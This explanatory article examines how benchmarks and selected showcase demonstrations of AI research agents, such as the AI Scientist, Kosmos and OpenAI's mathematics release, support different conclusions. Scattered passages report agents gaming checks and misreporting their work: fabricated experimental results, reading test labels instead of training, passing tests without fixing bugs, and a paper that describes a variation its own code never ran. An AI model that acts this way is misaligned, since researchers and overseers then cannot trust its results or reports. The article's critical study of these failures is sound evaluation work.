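# Benchmarks and Showcase Demonstrations of AI Research Agents

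## What counts as a demonstration and what counts as a benchmark

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out steps of scientific research. It runs code, searches the literature or sends instructions to laboratory equipment. Much of what the public knows about how well these agents work comes from demonstrations and benchmarks. In a demonstration, an agent's developers or users describe what it achieved in cases they picked themselves. In a benchmark, evaluators set a fixed list of tasks and score every attempt by the same rule. For much of 2024 and 2025, developers announced discoveries by their agents, while systems of the same general kind scored well below human experts on new benchmarks.

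### What a research agent does

A system is usually called an agent if it makes decisions itself. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), requires that the system select the next action within at least one stage of research. A program that reads an error message, rewrites its own analysis script and runs it again is an agent in this sense. A chatbot that gives a chemist a reaction temperature is not, because the chemist decides what to do next.

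A language model only produces text, so developers run it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a scaffold as code that prompts the model to follow a procedure, perhaps with a Python console attached. Any score for "a model" on a research task is therefore that model's score in a particular scaffold, and may differ in another.

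A researcher chooses a question, reads the literature, designs a study, carries it out, analyses the data and writes it up. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) divides research into similar stages. Some agents handle a single stage, while others attempt all of them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an agent of the second kind, the AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and puts it through an automated review.

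The output of some research stages is much easier to check than that of others. An evaluator can run code and compare the result with a known number. Nobody yet knows whether a new hypothesis is true, so judges instead rate how novel and plausible it sounds. Ding and colleagues find the strongest checks around coding and execution, and much weaker ones around choosing what to study and deciding whether a finding is real. Benchmarks need a check that works the same way every time, so they tend to cluster in the middle of the research process.

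### Four properties

A demonstration differs from a benchmark in who chose the cases, whether anyone counted all the attempts, who or what judged the result, and how much people helped the agent.

Demonstrations and benchmarks differ most visibly in how their cases are chosen. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (May 2025) announced that Robin, a system from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, had identified the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. They described Robin as a workflow for finding treatments for any human disease, but their evidence concerned only one. Choosing a promising case is legitimate, and human scientists do it too, but a single chosen case gives no rate of success across diseases. Benchmark designers pick tasks without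 regard to how a particular agent will do on them. For *ScienceAgentBench*, a test of scientific data analysis, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew 102 tasks from 44 published papers and had nine subject experts check them. Even so, a benchmark samples only the research that evaluators can package as tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that suited their format, and dropped four early on because the programs ran too long or were awkward to set up.

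It also matters how many attempts were behind a reported number of successes. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) is unusually frank about this. The system's developers generated about ten ideas to get one that worked for each paper they started from. Human reviewers filtered out some of the rest, and others failed to beat the existing method. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found that the developers of 16 had disclosed how they selected the results they showed. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

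A demonstration can still report how many problems the system tried and how often it failed. Tao and three collaborators tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs to search for mathematical constructions, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. This was not a benchmark, because the mathematicians chose the problems and learned to write better prompts as they went.

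Counting attempts also requires a decision about what to count as success. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which deals with robotic laboratories, recommends fixing that unit before the study begins. One possible unit is the valid observation, and the rate is then

valid observations ÷ attempted experiments,

where the bottom number includes every trial that began, interrupted and failed ones too. A well-run experiment with a negative result counts as valid here. A laboratory could thus report a very high rate of valid observations without having discovered anything, and anyone who switched from one unit to the other after seeing the data could make smooth operation look like discovery.

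A verifier is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. In mathematics it may be a proof checker, a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows. In machine learning it is often a score on data the agent has not seen. For a figure or a manuscript it may be a written rubric, an expert reviewer or another language model. The agent's own account of its work is a poor verifier. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a test called MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that this was eight of ten tasks. Even that small sample is reason enough to check an agent's code and logs before believing its paper.

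Benchmark verifiers also make mistakes. On 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench-Lite, a collection of real software bugs, agents passed the checks without correctly fixing the bug, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The advantage of a benchmark is that the same verifier grades every agent, so an outsider who finds a flaw in it can estimate how much the flaw distorted the scores.

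Human help is the hardest of the four to pin down. Ding and colleagues found that people contributed to at least one stage in 21 of the 24 systems they examined, by supplying a topic, a code template or a baseline paper, or by approving individual steps. With Robin, people carried out all the physical experiments, while the system generated the hypotheses, chose the experiments and analysed the data. Benchmarks include human help too, but the evaluators write it into the task beforehand and give every agent the same amount. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a test built from whole studies in computational biology, specifies which tools, parameters and filtering rules the agent should use. Someone who saw only the score might credit the agent with a study design that came from the original scientists.

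Some evaluations fall between demonstrations and benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, advocate giving an agent one long task in a real setting, letting people step in when it gets stuck, recording each intervention and then reading the logs closely. Such a trial resembles a demonstration but is much better documented. They concede that it has a sample size of one and that nobody can reproduce it exactly.

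### One agent, two results

Demonstrations and benchmarks can support very different conclusions about the same agent, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a company builds an agent that searches public genetic data for existing drugs that might slow a disease. On any one disease, a single run has a 10% chance of producing a lead that works in cell culture. The company runs the agent once on each of 30 diseases. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, and the company should expect about three successes. It tests the leads in its laboratory, finds one with a striking effect and publishes an accurate paper about it.

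A university group now takes 100 diseases of the same sort, runs the agent once on each, and counts how many leads hold up. The agent scores 10%, while specialists who spend a week on each disease score 60%. Readers of the benchmark learn that the agent does a sixth as well as a specialist, although newspaper readers had heard of the same, unaltered agent as a machine that discovers drugs.

The usefulness of the agent with a 10% success rate depends largely on the verifier. About 27 of the company's 30 runs fail, and if the laboratory test wrongly passes one failure in ten, it will let through nearly three false leads alongside the three real ones, so about half of the apparent successes will be false. A 10% success rate is close to useless if checking takes two years and a clinical trial, but with a perfect and nearly free check, such as a proof checker, the company could rerun the agent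 many times and discard the failures.

### What a benchmark score depends on

The specialists' 60% in this example is a human baseline, the score of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, and those conditions matter a lot. In *PaperBench*, a test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) recruited people with or working towards doctorates in the field. They scored 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. The human figure is the best of three attempts, after 48 hours of effort, on three of the benchmark's 20 papers. It shows little more than that skilled people given two days outscored o1 on those three papers.

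Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into choosing the scaffold, budget and prompts that get the best performance from a model. Chen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet under two scaffolds. With the simpler one, which let the model run its program and fix its errors, it solved another 10.8% of the tasks at about one seventeenth of the cost. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has yet found a good way to use it.

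Leakage inflates scores. It occurs when answers, or hints to them, reach the agent through its training data or the task files. In preliminary runs, Chen and colleagues found that some agents read the correct labels from the test data instead of training a model to predict them. The researchers replaced those labels with dummy values and removed a few data points from many of the test sets so that a program reproduced from memory would give the wrong output.

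Finally, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates one system from another. The ceiling can be below 100%, since some tasks may have faulty answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, based on how close the leading systems' scores were to each other.

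### The puzzle of 2024 and 2025

Demonstrations came with large claims. In 2024, the company Sakana AI and its academic partners presented the AI Scientist as a system that could automate the entire research workflow. A year later, FutureHouse wrote that Robin had automated the key intellectual steps of the whole scientific process. On benchmarks, however, the best agent in ScienceAgentBench's main comparison solved 32.4% of the tasks in October 2024, with three attempts at each. That same month, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the best setup reached at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. In April 2025, the best agent on the full PaperBench scored 21.0%.

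Using the AI Scientist as their example, Chen and colleagues argued that an agent can automate data-driven discovery only if it can complete every essential task in the workflow, such as building a model, analysing data and drawing a figure. They concluded that evaluators should test each task separately before anyone claims end-to-end automation. They thought this more informative than having a language model review the finished papers.

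This is a persuasive argument against claims of full automation. It is weaker against the claim that an agent has discovered something, because an agent that fails two tasks in three can still produce a real finding if its developers run it often and keep what works. The low scores and the announcements could both be accurate. They also concerned partly different things. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat assessing genuine scientific contributions as a direction for future work, and most of the evaluations they selected establish that an agent performed a defined task correctly.

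Kapoor and colleagues add that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores overstate how well agents handle messier work. An agent may also fail because a website required proof that its user was human, or because the evaluators could not afford to give it a large budget on each of hundreds of runs.

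Many of the launch scores have since risen steeply. On the public leaderboard *mle bench*, the medal rate among entries not marked for leakage reached 61.3% by February 2026. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report near-saturated or superhuman results on parts of LAB-Bench, a biology test from 2024. These gains raise the questions of what the original gap measured and where a gap remains. Long analyses may be one place, since the best model that Koch and colleagues tested in August 2026 scored only 0.48 on BixBench3, even with the method supplied.

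### Why forecasts and risk estimates depend on the answer

Anyone forecasting the pace of science needs to know why agents scored badly in 2024. If the main causes were clumsy scaffolds and small budgets, engineers could fix them quickly, and the isolated successes were early examples of what would soon be routine. If agents mainly lacked judgement about which questions are worth answering, their scores on prescribed tasks could reach the maximum while the rate of important discoveries changed much less. Companies also have a stake in this. Starace and colleagues offer PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, specifically the parts on autonomous AI and the automation of AI research.

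The average success rate matters most to a laboratory that wants to delegate its daily work. Estimates of misuse risk should use something closer to the best an agent can do with ample resources and some human help, because a person who wants one harmful result can discard the failures. Kapoor and colleagues support this with their own experiment, in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and took it through Apple's review process. The agent made two errors, one of which required a person to intervene. Development and submission cost about $25. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

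One success was enough to support that warning because a spammer loses almost nothing when a submission fails. This reasoning applies less well to a biology laboratory, where each failure uses up materials and weeks of work, and where an untrained person may not be able to tell success from failure.

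## Demonstrations carried out on computers

When all of an agent's experiments are computer programs, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so developers can run the agent many times and publish the best results. The AI Scientist writes machine-learning papers, Kosmos analyses datasets that scientists give it, and an unreleased OpenAI model worked on open problems in mathematics. The developers of these systems disclosed very different amounts about failed attempts.

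### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built the AI Scientist with partners at Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, divides the system's work into four phases.

In the first, a language model builds a list of research ideas within a subfield of machine learning that the user names. It writes a title, rationale and experimental plan for each. It then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea too similar to published work.

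The agent runs its experiments in the second phase. In the original version, people supplied a working program as a template and the agent modified it. The newer version, which produced the headline result, writes its own program and improves it by tree search, in which it tries several variants and develops the best ones further. It first gets a simple program working, then tunes the settings, then runs the main experiments, and finally changes parts of the method to see what each contributes. For the workshop papers, the agent could try up to 21 variants in the first step and 12 in each of the others, with up to an hour of computing per variant.

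In the third phase, the agent fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and spends 20 rounds looking for papers to cite. In the fourth, an Automated Reviewer, also a language model, scores the manuscript. Producing a paper takes from a few hours to 15 hours. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, put the cost at around $140 in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

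The team wanted the output judged like any other paper, so with the organisers' agreement it submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects negative results and pitfalls in deep learning, and the team included this theme in the agent's prompt. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript, which reported a negative result about a method meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept and 7 an accept. The other two manuscripts did not meet the bar for acceptance.

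People chose which work went forward at three stages but did not edit the manuscripts. They first checked whether an idea suited the workshop and was within reach of current models. They then discarded experiments that had code errors, a design that did not match the hypothesis, or no successful run in the first two steps. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and excess length. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives a simpler account, in which the team looked at the generated papers and submitted the three it thought were best.

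One paper also needed help with its subject. The workshop encouraged real-world applications, and real-world data often takes manual preparation. The team therefore picked several datasets from Kaggle, changed the prompt to steer the agent towards fields such as agriculture and public health, and chose from the resulting ideas one that suited a dataset on pest detection. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives the counts:

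| Submitted manuscript | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups | Workshop reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 | 6, 7 and 6 |
| Label noise calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | below the bar |

The three submissions, one of them successful, came from 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups. The team argues that its filtering only saved money, because without it the agent would have produced the same three manuscripts along with many others. This is a good defence of the claim that the machine wrote the paper. It also fits the prices, since even 37 write-ups at $140 each would cost only about $5,000.

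Submitting all 37 papers to a workshop with 43 submissions would have been impractical. That justifies selecting some of them, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the machine did all the research. Somebody had to pick one of 24 write-ups for the successful entry, and recognising which work is worth submitting is a large part of a scientist's job. The selection also makes the success rate hard to state, since one in three is too generous when the team chose the three, and one in 37 is probably too harsh when reviewers never saw the other 34.

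The workshop also had a fairly low bar, accepting 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each have an independent 70% chance, at least one will be accepted 97% of the time, and about two will be accepted on average. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could get one in three papers accepted at such a venue. The team's researchers also reviewed the manuscripts and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

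According to Sakana AI, the successful paper scored higher than 55% of the papers written by people. The workshop never formally accepted it, because the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-written paper after review. The organisers therefore skipped the final step, at which they could still have rejected it, but said they would very likely have accepted it.

### An outside test, and a run without filtering

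An independent group had already tested the original, template-based version of Sakana's AI Scientist. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked it to study ways of cutting the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. An undergraduate spent about 15 hours writing the template. The group supplied two starting ideas, and the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, added ten.

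The agent labelled all 12 ideas as novel, although several were well known, including micro-batching, an established way of splitting up training data. Beel and colleagues blame the literature search, which matched keywords without any deeper reading. Five of the 12 experiments failed because the agent could not fix its coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts with a median of five references. Four of these manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

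One of the failures would be hard to spot from the paper alone. The agent meant to test a lower-energy way of checking a model's accuracy at several settings, but its code left the setting at 2 throughout and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The results made the lower-energy method look better than the standard one, which is impossible by design because the method can only save energy. Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, but were impressed that each one cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human effort.

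The test covered only one topic, one small dataset and one template, and it used a model from May 2024. It still shows what the system usually produced at that time better than the workshop paper does, because the group reported every result. The Sakana team's second filter would have removed crashed experiments like the five in this test before anyone else saw them.

Newer models seem to complete research projects much more reliably. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran an ordinary coding agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on a laptop five times in a row and published all five papers. In each run, the agent chose its own question, ran the study and wrote a draft within 12 hours. A model from another company then re-ran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent had two hours to respond. All five runs produced a complete paper whose numbers others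 can recompute, and no person gave the agent research advice.

Fujimura's design also has weaknesses. The only outside judges were other AI models, which rated the papers at or near workshop level, so their ratings can't be compared with the scores of 6, 7 and 6 that people gave. Fujimura decided to count the first of the five runs, a pilot, after seeing three of the later results, and reports this as a departure from the plan.

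Human judgement also entered earlier in the process. Fujimura repeatedly rewrote the instructions over 13 development runs, and changes of a sentence or two about the research area coincided with large shifts in what the agent studied. When the instructions set the field to computer science, the agent proposed studies of caches and coding tools. After Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about societal problems, 14 of 15 proposals concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of pollutants in drinking water. Even when an agent takes no advice during a run, its choice of subject may still reflect the influence of a person who saw the previous runs.

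### Peer review as a judge

The case for the AI Scientist rests on the opinion of three reviewers, so it matters how far reviewers agree with one another. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2021. It sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives the results, leaving out withdrawn papers:

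| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees agreed on 561 of 764 papers, or 73%. Because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rates would have agreed on about 61%. Of the 206 papers the first committee accepted, the second accepted just under half, while a committee choosing at random would have accepted about a quarter. The reviewers did better than chance, but acceptance still depended a great deal on which committee a paper got. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the conference's programme in 2014, had run a smaller version of the experiment that year, and their two committees also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

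These figures do not transfer directly to a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, but they suggest that a second panel could easily have reached different verdicts on the three AI-written manuscripts, in either direction. The accepted paper's scores were close together, so its acceptance is less likely to have been pure luck than if it had depended on one enthusiastic reviewer.

A deeper problem is that reviewers usually read the paper and not the code. They can judge whether the question is interesting and the argument is coherent, but they mostly have to trust that the program did what the text describes. That trust is usually reasonable with human authors, but much less so with an agent that leaves a setting at 2 and writes as if it had varied it. Fujimura cites work by Luo and colleagues, who found that checkers catch faults such as data leakage and selecting results after the fact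 far more effectively from logs and code than from the finished paper. The Sakana team did review the code of its own three submissions. Acceptance at a workshop is therefore decent evidence that an agent can write a paper specialists find worth discussing, but rather poor evidence that the finding is true.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, built by the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, works with data that scientists have already collected. Several of the company's researchers also worked on the drug-finding system Robin. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that earlier agents lost coherence after a limited number of actions, and that they built Kosmos to keep working for longer.

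A scientist starts a Kosmos run by supplying a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature. It stores summaries of their results in a structured record of the run's findings so far, which the developers call a world model, and uses this record to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and, on average, executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to code or a publication.

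Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries from fields including neuroscience, materials science and genetics. Three reproduce results that human scientists had already found, and the developers describe the other four as new contributions. The reproductions are easier to judge because they can be compared with the scientists' results. In one, Kosmos received data on the chemistry of mouse brains that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the researchers' unpublished analysis, that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 molecules matched theirs, and its estimates of how much the levels had changed were almost identical.

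Kosmos also went further than the researchers and concluded that the brains were not making extra nucleotides from scratch. The developers point out that the data could not settle this, because it showed only the level of each molecule at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. Another of the three reproduced findings had already been published. Kosmos did not look it up during the run, but the underlying language model may have been trained on it.

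People did more than supply the starting files. Kosmos worked best with clearly labelled and properly normalised data, and the wording of the objective affected the direction of its research. The developers mention that preliminary runs for three of the seven discoveries gave different results depending on how they had prepared the data, but they do not show those results. For a finding about brain cells containing tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, they let Kosmos run for 35 cycles and then decided that its report from cycle 8 was more cohesive. They wrote new titles and summaries from that report and had Kosmos use them as a guide for the final version. This is a sensible way to use a research tool, but human choices partly shaped the published report.

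The developers confirmed some of the new discoveries with their own tools. In two cases they gave their data-analysis agent the original dataset and Kosmos's claim, and asked it to test the claim five times. All ten runs supported Kosmos's claims. This shows that the analysis is repeatable, but the checking agent was of the same kind as the one that did the original analysis, so both could make the same mistake. Tests on other groups' data are stronger evidence. In one such test, which used data from human brain tissue, four of five runs agreed with Kosmos.

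For a broader measure of accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check each one. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find backing for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. Overall 79.4% held up. The counts below are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages:

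| Type of statement | Held up | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The last row matters most, because a discovery is nearly always a synthesis. Kosmos was much better at calculating correlations than at interpreting them. The developers suspect that it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and the evaluators noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. The figure in that row is very uncertain because it is based on only 19 statements, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%. The evaluation also covered only three reports, which the developers chose.

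The developers also report that a single run does about six months of research, and they estimated this in two ways. The first is a formula. They assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete one data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. An average run includes 166 analyses, so

(1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours) ÷ 174 hours per month ≈ 4.1 months.

More than half of this total is reading time, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. A good researcher saves time by knowing what to skip, so the formula credits Kosmos with work that an expert might never have done.

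The six-month figure comes from the second method. The developers asked the academic groups they were collaborating with how long the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them. The seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. These scientists knew their fields well, and their answers reflect the value of the findings better than a count of papers does. But they were collaborators on the project and were guessing about work they had not done. Neither method involved timing scientists on the same task.

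Both estimates also leave out the time spent finding errors. One line of argument in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, and at 79.4% accuracy about five of them will be wrong. The developers concede that people with deep expertise need a lot of time to pick out the valuable discoveries, and that no automated method can do it reliably. The net saving is therefore less than six months, but nobody has measured how much less.

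### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Results are far easier to check in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company describes them as a broad range of new results and says it took advice on the release from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

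The procedure was simpler than the AI Scientist's four-phase process. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People supplied the problems and prompts but, for most of the results, did not steer the model while it worked.

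Because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, outsiders can work out a success rate. The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or just under 6% of all the problems attempted. The count of 722 manuscripts is a poor measure of the achievement because it includes nearly two for each of the 372 problems.

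The 6% success rate is low, but these were open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Leech and colleagues count 90 solutions among the 500 open mathematics problems that AI systems rank as most important, and consider at least three of them worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. They estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At a 6% success rate, OpenAI paid for about 17 attempts per complete solution, which would total roughly $1,700 to $17,000 if failed attempts cost the same as successful ones.

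OpenAI had disclosed less two months earlier, in August 2026, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, each with a computer-checked proof. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) remarked at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The omission did not make the proofs less correct, but readers could not tell whether the model solved nearly every problem it tried or one in a hundred.

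Even a disclosed success rate depends on the list of problems, and a longer or harder list lowers it. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the difference does not show that the model got worse. A company could also raise its rate by leaving out problems it expected the model to fail. The October figure counts problems, not attempts, so it does not show how often the model had a second try in the minority of cases that took more than one prompt. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

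The strongest part of this demonstration is its verifier. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. A confident tone or an elegant layout cannot affect the checker's result. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this usually takes far less time than checking the proof.

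Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the other results, and some of those arguments had faults. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. That is much lower than the one in five Kosmos statements that experts refuted, but the two figures measure different things. The experts checked every statement in their sample, while four days was not enough for anyone to read 722 manuscripts closely.

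OpenAI's model also had less to do in the mathematics release in one respect, because it started from questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely and judged important. The AI Scientist had to find a question, and Kosmos had to decide which patterns in a dataset deserved attention.

### The three demonstrations compared

Of the three, only the OpenAI release allows a reader to calculate how often the system succeeded across everything its developers gave it.

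| | AI Scientist | Kosmos | OpenAI's mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026, on a 2025 workshop | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| What people supplied | Workshop theme, data for one paper, filtering at three stages | Dataset and objective, with summaries written by hand for one discovery | Problems and prompts |
| Known attempts | 161 ideas, 30 experiments, 37 write-ups | Seven discoveries shown, with further runs behind at least three | About 4,000 problems |
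| Judge | Workshop reviewers | Expert scientists for accuracy, collaborators for time saved | Lean for 42% of results, mathematicians for the rest |
| Result | One of three submissions scored above the threshold | 79.4% of 102 statements held up | Solutions or progress on 372 problems, with three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Main claim | Automation of research from idea to paper | Six months of research in one run | New results on open problems |

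## How selection separates the best result from the typical one

The same agent can produce an impressive demonstration and a low benchmark score, as in the earlier example of the drug-finding company. A few short formulas show how much the two can differ and when a rare success is worth having.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

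1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a test of machine-learning research, reports that an agent beat the methods it was given in one of 15 runs, so a realistic value of p is 1/15. If a developer ran such an agent ten times, the formula gives a chance of 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50%, of at least one success to announce. After 44 runs the chance would pass 95%, although the average success rate would still be 6.7%.

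Evaluators call the chance that one attempt succeeds pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the measured success rate into the formula above. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this gives a biased answer. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away, and random errors pull the estimate down on average. Their alternative is to make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that succeed. Then

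pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The evaluator works this out for each task and takes the average.

Some jobs require an agent to succeed consistently. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Evaluators estimate it from c successes in n attempts as C(c, k) / C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts at a task, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, of which four contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. Its pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is therefore 97%, while its pass^3 is 17%. Pass@3 is more relevant to a mathematician who needs one proof, and pass^3 to a laboratory that wants to hand over its routine analysis.

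### Why more attempts help less than the formula predicts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Both assumptions tend to fail on real tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k estimator also assumes independent attempts.

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the published code of machine-learning papers and asked agents to write them, run the experiments and reproduce the results. With one function missing, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the tasks in a single attempt and 48.2% when given five. If its chance of success had been 35.3% on every task, five independent attempts would have solved 89%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, since extra attempts add little on tasks the agent nearly always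 solves and nothing on tasks it cannot solve.

Newer models show the same pattern, at least in office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts. It solved about 11% of the tasks every time and never solved another 11%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved practically all of them at least once and practically none of them all 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. Its pass@1 was 15 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the share of tasks a user could safely delegate to it was more than four times as large.

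*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an average success rate can't reveal such differences, and this applies to the 1 in 15 average as well. The agent made three runs on each of five tasks and succeeded once. Suppose its true chance of success was one in three on that task and zero on the other four. Ten runs on each task would then give a 98% chance of at least one success on that task and no chance on the others, an average of 20% instead of 50%. But a developer who made all 50 runs and published the best would still have a success to publish 98% of the time.

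Attempts at the same task also tend to resemble each other. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one task and found that the agent proposed variations of the same method in every run. If that method cannot beat the existing one, running the agent again will not help much.

### One success and an unknown number of failures

Readers learn little about p when a developer announces a success without saying how many attempts it took. The table gives the chance of at least one success for a weak agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts and a strong one that succeeds on 90%.

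| Attempts | Weak agent (p = 1%) | Strong agent (p = 90%) | How strongly a success favours the strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 90 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | almost 100% | about 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

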